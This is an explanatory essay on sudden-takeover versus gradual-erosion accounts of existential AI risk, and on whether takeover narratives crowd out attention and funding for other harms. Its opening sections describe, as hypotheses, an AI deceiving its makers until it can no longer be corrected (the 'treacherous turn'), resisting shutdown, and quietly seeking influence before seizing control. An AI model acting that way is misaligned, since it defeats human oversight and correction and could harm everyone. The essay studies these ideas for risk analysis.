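# Sudden-takeover and gradual-erosion stories of AI risk, and their effect on priorities and funding

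## Two pictures of how AI could go wrong

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly have one of two outcomes in mind. In a sudden-takeover story, AI systems seize control from humans in a short, decisive episode. In a gradual-erosion story, humans lose influence over their economies, governments and culture step by step, without a single moment of takeover. People who tell either story usually treat the outcome as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential.

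The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that a sudden catastrophe calls for central control of the most advanced systems, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, while slow decline calls for a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. A legislator or funder who considers only one of these stories may not prepare for the other danger.

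### Sudden takeover

Kasirzadeh traces the fear of machines taking control to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote about the possibility in 1863, and then to Alan Turing and to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics. The mathematician I. J. Good added the idea that it could happen quickly. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, credit Good with proposing in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion".

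The modern argument has four steps, and the first concerns goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, set out an early version in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that a machine's power to do something is not enough reason to expect that it will. A superintelligent machine could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but we should expect it to do so only if we have some reason to think it would have that goal. The same is true of killing people, so the argument has to explain how a machine could end up with harmful goals when its makers meant well.

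In Yudkowsky's account, AI could go wrong because training examples differ from the real world. He retells a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly on the researchers' own pictures but no better than chance on the Pentagon's. All the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Yudkowsky applies the lesson to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, and to value it. While such a machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it has powerful technology of its own, it might satisfy the same learned goal by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Researchers call such a system misaligned because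 its goals differ from those its makers intended. The difference stays invisible until the system is strong enough for it to matter.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard explanation of why a machine with an odd goal would take power, most fully in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Kasirzadeh summarises it as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go together with any final goal, so a very clever system need not be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals lead to similar sub-goals, because staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system has the single goal of making paperclips. Without any malice, it might eliminate humans to stop them from switching it off, and might turn their bodies into paperclips too.

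The third step is concealment, which Bostrom took further than Yudkowsky. The machine in Yudkowsky's chapter behaves well during development because it has no other way to reach its goal, while Bostrom's behaves well as a strategy. If it understands that its makers can still modify it or shut it down, it has a reason to cooperate only until they lose that ability. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". It makes the risk hard to test for, since a trustworthy system and a patient, deceptive one would both pass the same tests.

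The sudden-takeover story ends with what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one system to dominate the world. Yudkowsky's case that such a lead could develop quickly rests largely on an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The physicists had added uranium and graphite slowly and steadily. The reaction depended on how many further fissions each fission set off on average. If that number is below one, a reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor it reached 1.0006, and the reaction's intensity began to double every two minutes. Yudkowsky suggests that self-improvement in AI may work the same way, dying out if each improvement leads on average to slightly fewer than one further improvement and accelerating if it leads to slightly more than one.

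The analogy shows that a smooth build-up can end in a jump, but not that AI research contains such a threshold or where it would lie. Yudkowsky declined to offer narrow confidence intervals, and he defended assuming very large jumps partly on the grounds that this was the cautious assumption for planning. Even so, he illustrated a fast aftermath, in which a system that can work out how proteins fold might order custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories and have its own microscopic manufacturing within about a week.

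Two works published in 2025 brought this argument to a much wider public. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a forecast written as a month-by-month story. A fictional company automates its own AI research, its systems come to hide their aims, and in one of the two endings AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons in 2030. The second work is a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title states their conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a commentary from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, the book uses Chernobyl and the Titanic to argue that people might ignore such a warning because they struggle to believe in a disaster that the authorities have ruled out, even after it has begun.

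### Gradual erosion

Bostrom's 2002 list also included a slow catastrophe, in which evolutionary development wears away humanity's potential or its core values over a long time. But the usual starting point for the gradual-erosion story is Paul Christiano's blog post *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, opened by saying that failure would probably not look like a malicious system taking its creators by surprise. The first half of the post describes a gradual failure instead.

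In Christiano's account, gradual erosion happens because trial and error works well on goals that people can measure over a short period and badly on goals they can't. He contrasts persuading a voter with helping that voter work out what is true, and reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between progress on the two kinds of goal. A police force that relied on such systems would at first see complaints fall because the streets were safer. Later, complaints would fall because the force was hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. For a while, officials could notice the problem and choose better measures. As the arrangement grew more complicated, automated systems would take over that work too, and they would be optimizing for measures of their own.

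Christiano writes that there may be no point at which everyone agrees something has gone wrong. People would really be getting richer for a time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said nobody could then undo the change, because once society has handed its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world are machines, and they don't want it undone.

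Kasirzadeh introduced philosophical terms for the contrast between fast and slow AI catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligent system. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the slow route to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but dangerous in total.

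A thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", illustrates the accumulative hypothesis. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, forged video and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of authoritarian states, and citizens censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and populations that no longer trust any source of information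 can't organise a response, while regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh identifies three differences between this story and the paperclip story. Here the trouble begins with many AI systems, spreads through particular clusters of institutions, and builds up through disruptions that make one another worse. In the paperclip story, a single superintelligence would reach everything at once and accelerate in one direction.

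An obvious objection is that societies have collapsed before and humanity carried on. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, citing the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread quickly, but weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since the world did recover from it. MISTER also ends in blackouts and war, which is different from people losing their say to machines.

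*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known gradual-erosion account, is about that loss. It starts from the question of why large institutions serve ordinary people at all, however imperfectly. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on a second reason, which is that institutions have always depended on human labour and thought, and so have had to keep people fed, schooled and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

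The first example is the economy. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and around 60% of output has gone to workers for more than a century. Consumers influence what businesses produce by spending money, which they earn mainly by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages disappear and most people lose their power to direct what the economy produces. This can happen without any investor wanting it. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and young people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on government payments, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

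Culture has depended on people less visibly, because ideas needed human minds to carry them. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear along with them. That limit no longer holds if AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and the coverage entered the training data of later models. Models from unrelated companies will now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues grant that the actual harm has been small, but they are interested in Sydney as a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

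Finally, the state has needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in linking that need to the growth of more responsive government, because a ruler who depends on an educated workforce and a willing army has to give both something in return. Even a dictatorship needs human guards, who can refuse orders. A government that taxes AI companies and polices with AI systems would need far less from its citizens. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so can be less responsive to its citizens. Such income puts pressure on democratic institutions but doesn't always break them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one.

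Kulveit and colleagues think the connections between institutions are as likely to spread damage as to help healthy institutions rescue failing ones. Companies that profit from replacing workers will use the money to lobby governments and shape public opinion, much as the tobacco industry did. Attempts at rescue can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, citizens will depend on the state for their living, while the state will no longer depend on them for revenue. The policy would repair the economy but weaken democracy. All of this can happen through individuals and organisations responding to their incentives, without any AI system plotting against anyone.

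The gradual-erosion story depends heavily on how far institutions serve people because the institutions need them. If laws, habits and shared values do more to make institutions serve people than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, a rich society could stop needing human labour and still look after humans. No country has fully automated its economy, so the evidence on either side comes from analogy.

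### Misuse and structural risk

Many worries about AI fit neither story. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) provides the most useful terms for these. It starts from the already common division between misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend to do damage, as with an automated phishing campaign or a drone turned into a bomb. Accidents come from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road.

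Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a third category, structural risk, which is harm that arises from the way AI changes incentives, competition or the balance of power. It can occur without a malicious user or a faulty system. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains ran as designed. AI could have a similar effect by making hidden nuclear submarines easier to find. A country that feared losing its missiles might then strike first in a crisis, even if no AI was involved in the fighting. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the fault in such cases lies in the structure, and that no particular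 person or organisation was in the wrong.

The categories overlap in real events. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 even though, Zwetsloot and Dafoe report, it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that jerky stops would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Commentators first blamed the vision software, but the apparent accident had a structural cause in the competition between companies. Gradual disempowerment is the extreme case of structural risk, in which the structure is the whole of society.

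### Sorting the claims

The two stories differ in whether the harm comes in a short episode or builds up over years, and in whether any AI system seeks power for itself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, shows how much a story about power-seeking AI assumes. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, and that also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues does not require systems that make such plans.

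| | Some AI system seeks power | No AI system seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| Short episode | Sudden takeover: Bostrom's treacherous turn; *AI 2027* | Structural risk: a market crash among trading systems that all work as designed |
| Years | Gradual erosion: systems that gain influence legally and quietly, a variant in *What failure looks like* | Gradual erosion: Kulveit and colleagues; Kasirzadeh's MISTER |

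These questions yield a simple rule for labelling what a speech, a law or a grant description says about risk. Take each claim separately, find the main cause it gives for the worst harm it describes, and stop at the first "yes":

1. Do people deliberately use AI to do the harm? Label it misuse.
2. Do AI systems take control from humans in a short episode? Label it sudden takeover.
3. Do people lose influence, or does society lose its capacity to recover, over a long period? Label it gradual erosion.
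4. Does the harm come from incentives, competition or a shift in the balance of power? Label it structural risk.

A claim that gets four answers of "no", such as a warning about a faulty medical device, belongs to none of these groups. The words "main cause" matter for a story like MISTER, in which a cyberattack is fatal only because years of damage came before it. That story counts as gradual erosion. A warning about the same attack on its own would count as misuse.

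The second half of *What failure looks like* is harder to classify because it describes a slow slide that ends in a seizure of control. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence can gain it by performing well. Such systems could spread through the economy for years by being useful and looking harmless. Then a war or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures, the systems no longer gain anything by cooperating, and humans lose control for good. Christiano says this differs from an ordinary breakdown because it leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably can't get rid of. Their bid for control is therefore the main cause, so the story counts as sudden takeover despite its slow build-up. The first half of the post makes a separate claim, about measurement, and counts as gradual erosion.

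The post's tone is misleading. One commenter complained that its phrasing led readers to miss the robot armies it implied, and cited a Vox article as evidence.

A coup by humans who use AI is as quick and dramatic as any machine takeover, but the rule classifies it as misuse because humans are the ones seeking power. The label would change if the plotters' AI were described as having served its own ends all along. It would change again if the warning were that armies slowly lose the soldiers who might have refused to take part, which is the point Kulveit and colleagues make about the state. A study of whether vivid stories attract more attention should count coups separately within misuse, because they are as dramatic as a machine takeover but involve no hostile machine.

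The remaining case is an unintended economic collapse that unfolds in hours with no hostile system behind it. Kasirzadeh suggests it might start when trading programs react to one another's signals faster than people can follow, with each reaction amplifying the next. If every program works as designed, the collapse is a structural risk, despite its speed. If a single firm's faulty software is to blame, it's an accident and falls outside the four labels.

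## The view that takeover stories crowd out other risks

Crowding out means attention or money for one risk falls because another risk received it. Two groups of writers say takeover stories have this effect, but they disagree about which risks are neglected. Critics outside AI safety worry about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation. Writers inside the field worry about gradual disempowerment, in which institutions that no longer need people stop serving them. Outside critics often list misuse among the neglected harms, while Kulveit and colleagues put it with takeover among the risks that already get most of the work.

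### Critics outside AI safety

The complaint from outsiders that takeover stories crowd out other risks became prominent in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

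A June editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It said such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. These arguments come from the editorial's core passage, which appears in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial ended by dismissing "fearmongering narratives" and asking for serious discussion of actual risks. In a reply, *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) observed that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

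Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, was harsher, calling the extinction story a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). In the book *Unmasking AI* (2023), Joy Buolamwini, who worked with Gebru on a 2018 study of commercial face-classification software, also criticised the focus on existential risk. Buolamwini's examples of neglected harm range from lethal weapons to structural violence, which is the harm institutions do to people without anyone attacking them.

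Crowding out could happen even if everyone involved were sincere. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest statement of the outside view in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, and they think most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere but have overlooked the side effects. They would let some research on extinction continue. They object to making it a global priority because they think it can get in the way of work on known harms, whereas work on known harms also helps to prevent extinction. For example, a rogue system might need to trick people into building power plants for it, and defences against today's online scammers would make that harder. This argument holds only if such defences would still work against a much more capable opponent, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom doubt.

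Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously but reject how longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today, weigh those risks against present ones. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of saving a trillion future lives. Its expected value is 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. A rule that protects people from wrongful arrest by facial recognition can never match that figure. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other, but they think this cooperation breaks down in practice when one side's way of counting always overrides the other side's concerns.

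This arithmetic can't explain why gradual disempowerment would be neglected, since a permanent loss of human influence would also affect everyone who will ever live. Loi and colleagues make another argument that does apply to it, which is that longtermist methods, they suspect, favour risks with short causal chains because those are easier to model. In their example of a long chain, human rights violations erode democracy, countries lose the ability to coordinate, and nobody can deal with existential threats when they come. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but say longtermists pay it far less attention. They concede that it would take empirical research to show how common the bias is.

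A milder version of the outside view is that takeover is a real problem but a distant one. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent harms, arguing that resources are limited and general intelligence is remote. It bases this partly on the claim that AI agents are nowhere near doing AI research at the level of a human technician. AI progress has since made that claim outdated, which removes much of the case for waiting.

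### Critics inside the field

Kulveit and colleagues give the version of this view from inside the field in their introduction. They write that misuse and abrupt takeover "have motivated most of the work on AI existential risk". The technical work tries to keep AI systems honest or unable to use dangerous abilities, and the governance work develops rules for testing them. Kulveit and colleagues cite examples of such research but no count of papers, people or money, so their statement is an informed judgement about the field.

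They want different work because a solution to takeover might do nothing to prevent disempowerment. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. People who make clickbait videos often know that they are wasting their viewers' time, but they lose their audience if they make something better. Giving each of them a perfectly obedient AI assistant would not change that incentive.

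Duvenaud doesn't want less research on takeover. In the same interview, he called ordinary loss-of-control research "massively underinvested in" in absolute terms, and said that the question of how to align a whole civilisation was even more neglected in relative terms. In the future he considers most likely, people lose influence for a while, and then a faster takeover finishes the process. He also qualified the claim of neglect, saying that nobody opposes better institutions and that plenty of people outside AI already work on them, but that few of those people start by assuming that machines will be able to replace humans in every role.

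Kasirzadeh's complaint is that governments and companies use separate schemes for social, catastrophic, extreme and existential risks, so a danger that builds up across several of these categories can fall outside all of them. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem" and asks safety researchers to give equal attention to how social harms might combine into an existential threat. If Kasirzadeh is right that they can, the two versions of the complaint partly merge. The surveillance and disinformation that worry Gebru and AlgorithmWatch would then be early stages of an existential catastrophe, and neglecting them would be a mistake even for someone who cared only about humanity's survival.

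### How takeover stories could displace other work

Critics most often point to limited attention. Richards and colleagues note that people take cues from one another about what to worry about, so a whole society can end up focused on the same risk. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a BMJ ethics post, argues that catastrophe "sells too well" and that privacy and misinformation look trivial beside human annihilation. Experiments could test these psychological claims, but neither piece reports any. Duvenaud admits that the gradual disempowerment story is fuzzy and that any particular scenario sounds far-fetched, so it might struggle for attention even without competition from takeover stories.

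Money and lawmakers' time are limited too. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that funding goes to whatever society has named as a priority. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, a known danger on which the world spends relatively little because it is improbable and because problems like climate change are more pressing. Loi and colleagues list programmes where AI money has gone instead, including OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman systems and the UK's Alignment Project, which is backed by governments, companies, investors and philanthropists. The list shows that alignment research attracts funders, but not that privacy or labour research lost any, since a company that pays for alignment research might otherwise have spent the money on its own products.

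Critics also argue that takeover stories crowd out other risks by influencing who is treated as an expert. Amba Kak, a director of the AI Now Institute, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a *Journal of Medical Ethics* article, led by the bioethicist Nancy Jecker, that similarly accuses industry leaders and celebrities of monopolising the global debate.

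Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, which placed Max Katz in the office of US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that a funder worried about existential risk gained access to an important office. Evidence of crowding out would also have to show what Katz advised and whether anyone with other concerns lost the chance to be heard as a result. Some people with other concerns may have chosen not to take part. Richards and colleagues note that leaders in AI ethics did not sign either of the 2023 statements, and they blame a growing split between the two communities.

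Critics inside the field say a different set of experts is missing. Duvenaud, who claims no expertise in the social sciences, called the analysis in the interview amateur and hoped it would provoke historians, sociologists and economists to do better. Duvenaud thinks most economists stay away because they don't take seriously the idea of machines that compete with humans at everything, which would mean that takeover stories aren't keeping them out.

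The choice of tests may matter more than any of this in the long run, because companies and regulators tend to manage what they can measure. An opinion piece in Scientific American accuses AI companies of using research reports to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Richards and colleagues worry about rules as well as tests. They suggest that if researchers had to fill in a questionnaire about how their work might contribute to extinction, they might spend less time asking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased.

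Hardly any tests exist for gradual disempowerment. A laboratory can check whether one model will help design a pathogen or try to copy itself to another computer, but Kulveit and colleagues want to measure whole societies: the share of economic output that goes to AI systems, how many major corporate decisions they make, how much popular culture they produce, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. They also want to test how well models can influence people emotionally or invent new ideologies, since most benchmarks focus on science and mathematics.

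Some of Duvenaud's co-authors are trying to build a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" and have found it difficult. Duvenaud once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, since a sharp fall in infections might mean that people were replacing one another's company with virtual pleasures, but it might equally mean that public health had improved. Similarly, someone who relies on AI for every decision could be gaining power or losing it. Tests may also be scarce because researchers don't yet know how to write good ones.

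Measures against one risk can also make another worse, a more direct conflict than competition for funds. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the open release of AI models, which make sense for stopping a rogue system from emerging but could hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies. Duvenaud raises a similar problem from inside the field. People may need to physically own an AI for it to truly serve them, and fear of bioweapons could give governments a good reason to forbid that. Duvenaud is very worried about bioweapons but still expects the resulting controls to be excessive.

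### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues turned the outside complaint into a formal argument so that they could check each part. They call it the Distraction Argument and acknowledge that it is a reconstruction which no single critic may fully accept. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment; tech executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation; AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and political leaders aim their proposals at future AI.
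2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk from AI distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does existential-risk talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
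|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; investment could support work on both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate policy debates and favour self-regulation | Partly. Executives are prominent, but academics and civil society take part too | Unlikely; tobacco and energy executives dominated such debates by playing risks down | Arguing for self-regulation could, but it is common in any profitable industry |
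| Companies frame debate around future risks | Limited evidence. Google publicly admitted to biased images from its Gemini model | Unlikely; companies seem to use other strategies, such as restricting what staff may disclose | To some degree, if companies also played down present harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Recent evidence suggests not. California passed laws on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud | No; California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

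They also reject the second premise as it stands, arguing that one risk can gain attention and resources without another losing them. They do allow for some distraction. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend effort cleaning training data, which could be useless against an existential threat. Overall, they judge the claims behind the argument "largely unsupported".

The reply is most convincing about investment, because ChatGPT came out months before the open letters of 2023 and gave investors an obvious reason to spend. The evidence about politics is thinner, since Swoboda and colleagues take it from one US state and one executive order. Their main example, the California governor's veto, also supports the other side, because the legislature had already spent time on catastrophic risk when it passed the bill.

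A larger gap is that limited attention isn't among the four effects. In the formal argument, distraction comes from the behaviour of executives, companies and politicians. Richards and colleagues say that people can attend to only a few dangers at once, which would be a problem even if no executive mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues address this only in their remarks on zero-sum competition, where they rely mainly on a blog post in which Erich Grunewald found that interest in present harms was steady or growing.

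One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and has a stake in the answer. The other six have academic posts. Several critics of extinction talk have ties to the industry. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote the asymmetry argument with Richards, is a Google vice president. Brookings discloses that Meta donates to it, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2024 that current problems with AI deserved full attention. This weakens the suggestion that extinction talk is simply what large tech companies want people to hear, though it doesn't settle who is right.

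### Does the reply also answer the inside critics?

Swoboda and colleagues don't discuss gradual disempowerment. They treat existential risk mainly as extinction risk and name two routes to it, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI systems that pursue their own goals. Slow decline comes up only elsewhere in their paper, among critics' reasons for worrying less about superintelligence.

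Most of their evidence is therefore irrelevant to the inside version. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that takeover stories cause hype or help executives avoid regulation. Laws against deepfakes show that politicians still care about present harms, but they aren't evidence of whether citizens are losing influence over the state. A legislature could divide its time evenly between deepfakes and rogue superintelligence without ever considering that question.

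Two of the objections do carry over. The first is that even if research on disempowerment is scarce, takeover stories may not be the reason. The field may be small simply because it is new and difficult. Duvenaud says that progress on it is much harder, and the best-known paper on the subject appeared only in January 2025.

The point about zero-sum competition also applies here, as Duvenaud's career illustrates. He worked at Anthropic on the standard problem of acute loss of control, then helped write the leading paper on gradual loss of control. Concern about takeover can evidently lead people to work on other risks. How often this happens is unknown, and one case can't show that it outweighs the competition.

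Competition for people and funding is probably stronger within the field of existential AI risk than between that field and others. A privacy lawyer and an alignment researcher rarely apply for the same job. But someone who wants to reduce existential risk from AI may have to choose between testing models for deception and studying how states lose their dependence on taxpayers, and may ask the same funder to pay for either. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be "some tradeoffs", which matters more for the claim that takeover stories crowd out other work within the field than for the claim that they crowd out work outside it. Their objections don't refute the claim about work within the field, though it remains unproven.

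### Relative and absolute crowding out

People on both sides of this argument often misunderstand each other because "crowding out" can mean two things. Relative crowding out happens when a risk receives a smaller share of attention or money because another risk gained, though the total it receives may still grow. Absolute crowding out happens when a risk receives less in total than it otherwise would have.

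In an invented example, total spending on AI risk grows from $100 million to $200 million. Spending on everything except takeover grows from $40 million to $60 million, so its share falls from 40% to 30% even though the amount rises by half. If takeover stories caused the shift, this is relative crowding out. A critic who says other risks get a smaller share and a defender who says they get more money than before would both be right.

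Whether it is also absolute crowding out depends on what would have happened without the takeover stories. Other risks actually received $60 million. If total spending would have reached $200 million anyway, with the old 40% share intact, they would have received $80 million, so they lost $20 million. If takeover stories attracted all of the new money, spending would otherwise have stayed at $100 million and other risks would have received only $40 million at the same share, so they gained $20 million. The break-even point is a total of $150 million without the stories, since 40% of that is $60 million. Other risks are therefore no worse off if takeover stories were responsible for at least half of the growth in spending.

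Evidence that interest in present harms has held steady or grown therefore can't rule out either kind of crowding out, and a fall in their share of interest can't establish the absolute kind. Better evidence would come from decisions that clearly dropped work on one risk in favour of another. For example, a foundation with a fixed budget might have records showing that it ended a programme on surveillance or labour to pay for work on takeover, or a legislative committee might have dropped a hearing on biased hiring software to make room for one on superintelligence.

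Comparing funders could help where no such records exist. Some took up the takeover story after the spring of 2023 and others did not. If the two groups' support for other AI risks had been similar in size and growth until then, and the first group's support later fell behind, that would point to absolute crowding out. The comparison would be weaker if the first group had also changed in some other way at that time, such as by hiring staff with different interests. It would also have to count money that takeover stories brought in from elsewhere. A donor who started giving because of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and later paid for research on gradual disempowerment, would be evidence against crowding out.

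## Two views on which takeover stories displace little

Some writers doubt that takeover stories draw much attention away from other risks. One group thinks that hearing about one danger from AI makes people pay more attention to the rest. Another thinks companies and governments prioritize risks according to their own interests, and would set much the same priorities whichever story was popular. The two groups also disagree with each other, since only the first thinks the stories make much difference.

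### Grunewald's search for displacement

In 2023 people on both sides of the argument were confident but offered very little data. Grunewald (2023) looked for some in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. He worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to those worried about present harms. He treated the spring of 2023 as a sudden burst of attention to existential risk, from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 14 March and the pause letter eight days later to the one-sentence extinction statement of 30 May. If such attention displaces other concerns, some of them should have suffered during the burst or soon after.

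The evidence from government policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order that October covered privacy and job losses as well as bias and fraud, and Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects such as deepfakes, electoral interference and workers' rights. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with matters related to existential risk, which Grunewald accepted as some evidence of crowding out. He gave it less weight than the executive order because an international summit is a natural place to discuss global dangers, just as an environmental summit is more likely to discuss climate change than litter.

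His most ambitious measurement used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. He chose 14 topics, from "algorithmic bias" to the names of prominent critics and their organisations, and estimated how far interest in existential risk raised or lowered interest in each. General excitement about AI could raise interest in every topic, so his model treated searches for AI as a separate cause. For ten of the 14 topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect of existential risk from zero. When interest in existential risk rose, so did interest in the linguist Emily Bender, by 0.4 standard deviations, and in Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, by 0.3. (A rise of 0.3 takes a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile.) Interest in copyright fell by 0.3, and interest in "AI ethics" by 0.1.

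Grunewald named only copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, although the estimated range for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero. His check on the model was not very reassuring, because interest in existential risk had a smaller estimated effect on searches for Yudkowsky (0.1) than on searches for Bender, who rejects the idea. This could be because journalists who report a warning look for someone to dispute it, or because the model is flawed. Grunewald conceded that the model left out likely causes and called its results weak evidence.

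He also counted Twitter followers. Critics who focus on present harms seemed to gain followers faster during and after the burst than before it, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump.

In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 to spend over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it. Grunewald warned that foundations can take months to settle a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have shown up yet. His figures therefore rule out an immediate collapse in funding but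 not a slow decline.

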